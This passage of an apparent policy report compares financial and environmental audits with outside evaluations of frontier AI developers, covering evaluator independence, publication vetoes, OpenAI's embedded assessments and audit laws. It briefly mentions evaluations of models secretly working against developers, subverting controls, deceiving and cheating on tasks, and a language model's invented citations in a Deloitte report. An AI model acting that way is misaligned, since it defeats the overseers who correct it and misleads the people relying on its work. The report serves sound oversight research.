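Moroney, Windsor and Aw (2012) scored environmental reports by large Australian listed companies and found that companies with outside assurance disclosed better information than those without it. Whether the assurer was an accountant or a consultant made no significant difference. Pflugrath, Roebuck and Simnett (2011) ran an experiment in which financial analysts in Australia, Britain and the United States judged a company's social responsibility report. The analysts tended to find the report more credible when an accountant had assured it, which is evidence about accountants' reputation but little evidence about their skill.

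These measures are only indirect evidence of how well assurers find errors. A firm can score well by writing a thorough assurance statement, even if it missed a factory. Companies also choose their assurers, so a well-run company with good data may be more likely to hire a large accounting firm. A better study would give accountants and engineers the same report with known errors in it and count how many each group found.

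Accountants who check carbon reports seem to do about as well as consultants on the outcomes researchers have measured, which modestly supports the claim that accountants can learn a technical subject. Accounting firms also put engineers and environmental scientists on these teams. The weakness in the firms' work was its narrow scope, which they largely chose themselves. Carbon reporting is also a much easier subject than frontier AI, because it has published methods for converting litres of fuel into tonnes of carbon dioxide, while nobody has an equivalent method for converting test scores into a probability of catastrophe.

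### Alleged fabrication in SOC 2 reports, and Deloitte's refund

Accountants already claim to have mastered SOC 2 reports, so failures there need an explanation other than unfamiliarity. The largest recent case concerns Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar schemes in days. In January 2026 it told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers (Inc., *The Delve scandal*). Delve collected the evidence, and outside accounting firms signed the reports.

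In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous group that described itself as former customers, accused Delve of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. In *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the group also alleged that the supposedly American auditors were Indian "certification mills" that approved whatever they received. The group relied on a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports the group examined were nearly identical.

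These remain allegations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that Delve denies them and says it supplied standard templates, while independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. Accorp, one of the accused firms, denies any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog DevelopmentCorporate.

All 259 of the leaked Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time, recorded no security incidents, and Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* treats this as close to impossible. The likelihood depends on how common reportable incidents are. If each company had a 5% chance of one, the probability that all 259 had none would be less than one in 500,000. But many of these companies may have been small, and a SOC 2 report doesn't have to mention every minor incident. With a 1% chance each, the probability would be about 7%. The identical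 wording is harder to explain, especially as the reports apparently shared grammatical mistakes. Templates can account for matching descriptions of the tests, but an auditor who had looked at 493 companies should have found more differences between them.

If the allegations are true, the failure came from incentives. The customers wanted a report quickly, the software company wanted customers, and the auditors wanted volume. None of them needed a thorough examination. The customers' own clients did, but they had no part in arranging it. The accused firms are very different from the Big Four, and the six frontier developers are too prominent to use a certification mill. The main similarity to frontier AI is that readers can't tell from a signed report how much work the auditor did.

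In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that cited nonexistent work and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model in preparing the report. The case is weak evidence about AI audits because it concerned one report on a welfare compliance system, the corrected version kept its recommendations, and the failure to check sources was an ordinary lapse of supervision. It does show that a large firm's quality review can miss AI errors that an outside academic noticed by reading the footnotes.

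### Inspection results for financial audits

The Big Four's financial audits show how well they do the work they know best. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States, published its latest results in August 2026. The figures below are the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

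| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The years refer to the inspections, and most of the audits were from the year before. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. The 2025 rate is therefore below the earlier low of 12% and far below the recent peak.

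A serious deficiency, which the PCAOB lists in Part I.A of its reports, means the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence. It does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's files and public filings but can't question the company's managers or open its books. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), none of the three deficient audits led to a corrected opinion or restated accounts.

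The rates also don't measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because the inspectors pick most audits for looking risky and review only parts of each. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they examined in 2025, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48. The 12 random audits had no serious deficiencies, but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate as high as 22%. The PCAOB warns that results are not necessarily comparable between firms or over time. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's advocacy body, also cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating the findings as a full assessment of a firm.

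George Kramer (2026), in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, doubts the latest improvement. He wrote that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and that chance alone would produce the actual fall about once in 14,000 times. Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient since the Trump administration replaced most of its board and cut its budget. He admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the inspection process confidential. The PCAOB's new chair used to work at EY, which had the largest fall of the Big Four. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

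BDO and Grant Thornton also improved a lot, which could reflect either better auditing or softer inspection. Both still had serious deficiencies in about a third of their inspected audits. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39% for all inspected firms in 2024, so the Big Four were well ahead of the rest even before the latest fall in deficiency rates.

Audits of brokerage firms, a specialised field with its own rules, do worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the Big Four's 8%, because it may include less serious faults and covers many small firms. It still counts against the idea that general audit training transfers easily to a specialised subject.

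Unfamiliarity with the subject does not explain most of the Big Four's remaining deficiencies. All three of Deloitte's concerned revenue, which every auditor learns to check early on. In one, the firm tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices the client used to record its sales, and its sample was too small. These audits bear little resemblance to assessments of frontier AI, because if an accounting firm tests too few of a frontier developer's safeguards next year, no inspector will have detailed standards or similar files to compare the work with.

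## How payment by the audited company affects findings

Auditors who understand a subject can still go easy on the company that pays them. This doesn't take a bribe, and it can happen in at least five ways:

- The auditor fears losing the client and softens a finding. FTI lost X as a client after its critical audit, which other firms in that market will have noticed.
- The auditor sells the client other services, or hopes to, and so has more to lose than the audit fee.
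- The company picks a lenient auditor in the first place. This can bias results even if every auditor is honest, because a company with something to hide can hire whichever honest auditor asks the fewest questions.
- The company pays for a narrow examination, and the auditor reports accurately on the part it saw.
- The company controls what the auditor may publish.

These problems need different remedies. For example, a ban on selling consulting services to audit clients does not stop a company from narrowing the scope of an audit. A company can also narrow the scope or control publication when the evaluator works for free.

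### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment arrangements change findings comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the plant and the regulator. The system had respectable protections on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. The regulator could strike off auditors who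 filed false reports.

Some audits were too cheap for the auditors to have taken all the readings they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300 at the time.

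The researchers started with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to fall under the audit rule. Within each region they randomly assigned half to a new system, then used the same criteria to remove ineligible plants from both groups. That left 473 plants for the audit years 2009 and 2010, with 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
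| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

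To check the audits, the researchers sent the same colleges to plants in both groups near the end of the second year. Auditors under the old system didn't know that anyone might check them. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

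Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average. The new system raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of the gap.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, they still found more truthful reporting at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired the firm directly, so differences in competence between firms can't easily explain the result.

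About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers also measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator penalized most harshly. That part of the result may not carry over to the White House accord, which has no regulator to impose penalties.

### Why nobody can credit a single change

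Every plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and surprise checks together, and the accuracy bonus followed in the second year. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not which parts were responsible. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which is probably too few plants per group to learn much. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the bonus helped, but it doesn't come from random assignment.

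The changes may also depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could accept the higher pay and still take a side payment from the plant. Checks would have less effect if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment at the old price would have left honest auditors losing money. Citing Gujarat as proof that a third party should appoint AI auditors assumes that one part of the package would work without the rest.

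The surprise checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI audits, because two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability, whereas two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. But a second team could check a random fifth of the parts of an AI audit that have definite answers, such as whether the developer reported every test run or whether a repeat test gives the same score.

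The auditors in Gujarat were small firms selling a cheap report that the regulator barely read. Duflo and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to other industries. One objection to applying them to the Big Four is that a global accounting firm has much more to lose from a scandal than these small firms did.

### Reputation, lawsuits and consulting fees

Arthur Andersen is the standard example of how much an audit firm can lose. In 2000, Enron, an energy company that collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. After the scandal, clients left Andersen, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and it stopped auditing listed companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

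The case also shows how the threat of ruin can fail to deter auditors. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had no good reason to risk its reputation for them, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended heavily on it. Similarly, losing a frontier AI audit would barely affect a Big Four firm but would hurt a partner who had built an AI practice around it.

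Researchers have tried to separate the effect of reputation from the fear of lawsuits by studying countries where investors rarely sue auditors or can't recover much. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) found that the share prices of KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3% around the main revelations of fraud at ComROAD, a German company KPMG had audited. More clients than usual also left the firm. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) found that about a quarter of the clients of ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, left as doubts about its work grew after another fraud. In both cases, clients apparently cared whether other people trusted their auditor.

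There is also some evidence that large audit firms resist pressure from large clients. Reynolds and Francis (2001) studied individual offices of the biggest American firms and found no sign that they treated their most important clients more leniently. If anything, the offices were stricter with these clients, perhaps because a failure at a big client leads to a bigger lawsuit.

The studies of consulting fees disagree:

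- DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined American companies in financial trouble and found no link between the other services a company bought and its auditor's willingness to warn that it might fail.
- Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying relatively more for other services were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts, and showed more signs of managing their reported earnings. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that much of the evidence on earnings disappeared once they allowed for how well the companies were performing.
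- Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link with fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, two services that Congress had just restricted. Corrections were more common where the auditor sold services that the company hadn't specified, and less common where it sold tax advice.

None of these studies assigned fees at random. A company that buys a lot of consulting may be growing fast or reorganising, which could affect its accounts no matter who audits them. Together, the studies make it hard to claim that consulting fees routinely corrupt large auditors, though they can't rule out an effect in particular cases.

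A company's power to choose its auditor may affect findings more than the fact that it pays the auditor. Lennox (2000) estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. This suggests that companies can shop for a favourable opinion even among auditors with reputations to protect.

Credit rating agencies also depend on their reputations, and many are paid by the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

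Concern for its reputation probably stops a Big Four firm from signing an opinion it knows to be false. It is less likely to stop the firm from accepting a narrow scope or a client's convenient definition, and large firms accepted both in the Facebook and platform audits.

### The Big Four's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft

Three of the Big Four have built part of their business on one developer's models. Rework, a software vendor, lists the deals in its blog post *All Four Big Four Firms Picked an AI Stack in 18 Days* (2026), which relies largely on reporting by Fortune.

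| Firm | Supplier | Deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | Anthropic | An extended agreement, made before May 2026, to use Claude across its client work |
| PwC | Anthropic | Training and certifying 30,000 American staff on Claude |
| KPMG | Anthropic | Claude licences for all its staff, about 276,000 people, starting with tax and legal |
| EY | Microsoft | An initiative worth more than $1 billion to extend Microsoft's Copilot to over 400,000 staff |

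Rework estimated that roughly 1.1 million people at the first three firms would be working with Claude by September. That figure seems to count all the firms' employees, since the PwC deal Rework describes covers only 30,000 people.

In a licensing deal the accounting firm pays the developer, so it has no fee to lose, but it has vouched for the product by adopting it. If KPMG audited Anthropic and found a serious fault in how Claude behaves, it would have to explain why it had given Claude to its entire workforce. The firms also presumably hope to earn fees by helping other companies use Claude, and a damning report would make those services harder to sell.

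The independence rules that apply to these deals are strictest for financial audits. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, a firm can't have a direct business relationship with a company whose accounts it audits, but it may buy the company's products as an ordinary customer. In 2004 a judge at the commission barred EY from taking new listed audit clients for six months because it had been in business with the software company PeopleSoft while auditing it. An audit firm that only buys Claude licences is probably an ordinary customer, but one that sells Claude projects jointly with Anthropic looks more like EY in the PeopleSoft case.

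The AICPA's code would usually be the main constraint when a firm gives an opinion on AI safeguards, because such an opinion isn't a financial audit. The code treats joint marketing, or distributing a client's product, as a "cooperative arrangement", and the firm loses its independence if the arrangement is material to either the firm or the client. At companies this large, even a big arrangement can be immaterial. Suppose KPMG pays $30 a month for each of its 276,000 licences. It would spend $99 million a year, or about a quarter of 1% of its revenue of roughly $40 billion. A joint sales arrangement of that size could be very important to the partners who ran it and still count as immaterial.

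The international ethics code also allows an audit firm to make ordinary purchases from a client, unless their nature or size creates a threat to independence. A firm that had rebuilt its tax practice around one developer's model should consider carefully whether the nature of that purchase creates such a threat, even if the price is small.

EY looks freer to audit Anthropic than the other three firms. EY's supplier, Microsoft, isn't one of the accord's six companies, but it holds a large stake in OpenAI, so EY would find it harder to justify its independence in an audit of OpenAI. The firm that audits a developer's accounts could generally attest to its AI controls too, but it would then have two fees to lose. At a minimum, a developer's board should ask any firm it considers how much that firm earns from work involving the developer's products, including work for other clients.

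### Who funds specialist evaluators

Specialist evaluators often present themselves as free of these conflicts, and some do refuse developers' money. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, that payment never depends on the result, and that some assessors decline it. METR has relied mainly on donations and declined to charge developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits.

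An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer still depends on it for access to its models. The developer decides who gets access, how much and for how long. If developers withdrew access, an organisation that exists to test frontier models would have little to do, and its researchers might leave for one that still had access. Losing access to one developer's models could hurt an evaluator more than losing one client would hurt a Big Four firm, because only a few developers are at the frontier and no one else can provide their unreleased models.

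Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, challenges the evaluators' independence on other grounds. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve evaluation organisations, wants developers to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's members belong to one network that grew with funding from the effective altruism movement. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and has been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another organisation in the network, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for Longview, a philanthropic adviser.

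Bak-Coleman, who dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", isn't a neutral critic. But the overlaps are real, and agreement between two evaluators is less reassuring when they share staff and donors. Donor funding can also create a financial conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the best-known funders of AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic.

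The direction of bias is harder to predict when it comes from donors or personal ties than when it comes from client fees. A donor who is worried about AI might welcome an alarming report, while an evaluator with friends at the developer might prefer a favourable one. An accounting firm's commercial interests nearly all favour the client, which makes its bias easier to allow for but doesn't reduce it.

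### Control over what evaluators publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared that reports would give away trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, Anthropic admitted that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

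Companies have reason to fear that an audit report will reveal their secrets, since an evaluator who reads training records could easily publish something a competitor would pay for. But a right to approve the report gives the company more power than it needs to protect those secrets. A weakness in a safeguard may be both confidential and embarrassing, and readers who can't see what the company removed can't judge whether confidentiality justified removing it.

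OpenAI's older contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing their research, according to excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025. The contracts' definition of confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. An assessor could therefore need OpenAI's permission to disclose the approval requirement. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical-minded evaluators did publish under these arrangements.

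METR used a milder version for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR published harsh conclusions although Anthropic had a veto. That is good evidence of how Anthropic behaved on one occasion, but it can't show whether evaluators leave things out of a draft because they expect the company to object.

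A developer can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Security researchers routinely give companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The case for waiting is much weaker when an assessor finds that the evidence for a model's safety is thin, because the company could release the model in the meantime.

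The evaluators set out their own terms on 18 September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both offered to let outsiders work inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes the open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They wanted evaluators to have:

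- independence from the company
- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor
- direct access to the board
- freedom to publish their results
- protection from retaliation
- colleagues from other organisations, with different specialities and points of view, in each company

The forum's members include METR and AVERI, so some of the organisations behind the letter could be hired for the work it describes. Most of the conditions would be just as useful to an accountant. Protection from retaliation would be hard to enforce, because a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back can say it needed different expertise.

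### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first "embedded assessments", in which outside evaluators work inside the company. The four organisations involved have quite different jobs. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

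| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is preliminarily agreed |
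| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period limits how soon people can move between an auditor and a client. American law, for example, bars a firm from auditing a listed company for a year after a member of the audit team becomes the company's chief executive or chief financial officer. AI evaluators need a similar rule because developers are the obvious next employers for evaluators' staff and can pay them far more.

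Other conflicts involve whole organisations. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may speak well of Goodfire's motives, as Mowshowitz thinks, but a rule about individuals changing jobs wouldn't cover a company that is considering buying its assessor. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, since the main readers of Goodfire's work are the researchers whose models it is examining, and nobody should count that work as an independent audit.

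Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to stress-test methods meant to stop models from scheming. One of its tasks now is to judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert controls. The earlier work gives Apollo knowledge that a newcomer would lack, but an accountant would still want to know whether Apollo helped shape any of the training it is about to assess.

OpenAI must approve each person from Transluce who will work on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for security is sensible, but it is odd to let a company decide whether its own examiner has a conflict of interest, because the company has little reason to object to a conflict that favours it.

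Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Disputes over access or cuts to the report go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and nobody outside OpenAI can settle them. Transluce can also take concerns straight to the committee, which will receive the uncut report. This is one of the better terms and resembles an accountant's access to a company's audit committee.

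The disclosure terms are better than those in the 2025 contracts because readers should at least learn that something is missing. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts weaken its evidence.

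Some of the restrictions cover the most useful evidence. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a month, but the logs no longer existed and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

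Many engineers may never get to speak to an evaluator about what they know. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

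Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says plainly that its own access isn't comparable to that.

### Apollo's complaint about its access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had earlier offered access to several models, training records, monitoring systems and evidence from internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Nightingale sided with Apollo and wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

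The two sides were still negotiating in early December. Chen's word "initial" suggests Apollo may get more, and outsiders can't tell what each side understood when it signed. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo accepted them anyway, much as an accounting firm might accept a narrow engagement in the hope of a better one next year.

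If a client withholds evidence that an accountant needs, professional standards bar the accountant from issuing a clean opinion. The client can't edit the opinion either, although it can often decide who reads it. No such rules protect Apollo, so it had to rely on going public, which works only if the evaluator is willing to annoy the company.

Chen said OpenAI was disappointed at what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision during talks. The other evaluators have probably read that statement too. Transluce hopes to follow its six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI hasn't yet finalised the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on the pilot while negotiating for the access it needs for the fuller assessment.

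## Who could qualify, appoint and inspect AI auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly inspected one another. About a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte. Congress responded to Enron and several other frauds with a law that took much of the oversight of auditors away from the profession. That law is the obvious model for making AI auditors more independent, but it is less useful as a model for making them competent.

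### What Congress changed after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in July 2002. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, treats the Act as a late step in a long history. It argues that every recognised assurance profession took decades to develop, usually in response to market failures and crises. The Act's main reforms dealt with separate problems.

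| Reform | Problem it addresses | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An auditor may not sell an audit client eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems and running internal audits | Auditors checked their own work and had consulting fees to protect | The audit fee, and tax work that the client's audit committee approves |
| The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the audit after five years | Partners grew too close to their clients | The firm can stay indefinitely (Deloitte has audited Procter & Gamble since 1890) |
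| An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Managers could threaten to dismiss an auditor who disagreed with them | The directors still work for the client and spend its money |
| A public body, the PCAOB, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them | Firms reviewed one another | Inspectors see a small share of audits, months after the auditor has signed |

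The client still pays the auditor under all of these rules. Congress ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms every few years, and GAO concluded in 2003 that requiring changes might not be the most efficient way to make auditors independent. The European Union later made listed companies change firms, usually after ten years, but the new firm depends on the client's fee as much as the old one did.

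When clients pay their auditors, it does less damage in financial audits than it might, because law and auditing standards fix what the auditor must cover. A frontier developer and its auditor can agree on almost any scope, so even if the accord's companies copied all four reforms, a developer could still get a favourable report by commissioning a narrow audit.

Some evidence suggests that public inspection improves audits. Several foreign governments, including China's, refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

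The PCAOB, which Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee the auditors of public companies, could hire people who had spent 20 years auditing companies and give them detailed standards to apply. A body inspecting frontier AI audits would have no such standards, and would have to recruit from the few people who can already judge a capability test.

The accord takes the idea of a board committee from this system, but the deadline for appointing the auditor is a month before the deadline for setting up the committee, so managers will presumably choose the auditor. A developer could easily fix this by letting the committee confirm or replace the auditor in February, and by publishing what else the company buys from the audit firm.

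### What European and state laws require

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of frontier models. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate security.

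The code lets a developer skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of experts, but it also means that the shortage can excuse a developer from the test. The developer still chooses the evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

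The code also provides for outside security reviews. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and American rules, suggests that developers use the code's model report as a single dossier that could also satisfy proposed audit requirements in Illinois and Michigan. Evaluators are scarce, and this would spare them some duplicated work.

California's frontier law, SB 53, doesn't require an audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can check what they say. A large developer must report how much outside evaluators were involved in its assessments, but it can comply by reporting that none were. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, which takes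 effect in January 2027, also dropped an annual audit requirement. A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly on 29 July 2026 would add to that law third-party verification of compliance, by a verifier that isn't an affiliate of a large developer.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026: one creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, and the other, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations". In analysing an early draft of the registry bill, a state Assembly committee noted that the draft neither required audits nor specified how to do them.

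SB 813 lost much of its force on the way to becoming law. When Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described the idea, which Fathom was promoting to state legislators, AI companies would have chosen whether to seek certification. The successive versions that CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces show what the legislature took out:

- The attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify models, for renewable terms of three years. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.
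- A later version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis of the June 2026 draft, the commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it.
- The final Act has neither the commission nor the legal presumption. It gives an existing state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the selection and regulation of organisations with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks.

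Removing the presumption was probably right, although it gives developers less reason to volunteer. A lenient certificate would have protected the developer in court and left the victim to prove the certifier wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

A verification organisation files its first annual report at least 12 months after the state designates it. If the agency starts designating organisations at its deadline, the first report will arrive in 2029. By then the accord's auditors could have finished two rounds of work without approval from any state.

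MLex (2026) expects California's laws to be a preview of what other states do in 2027. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether the state should use verification organisations and, if so, whether it could license them, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

On the day the six executives signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the bill's main terms:

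- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Developers would give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would also have to put safety plans in place and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at imminent risk.

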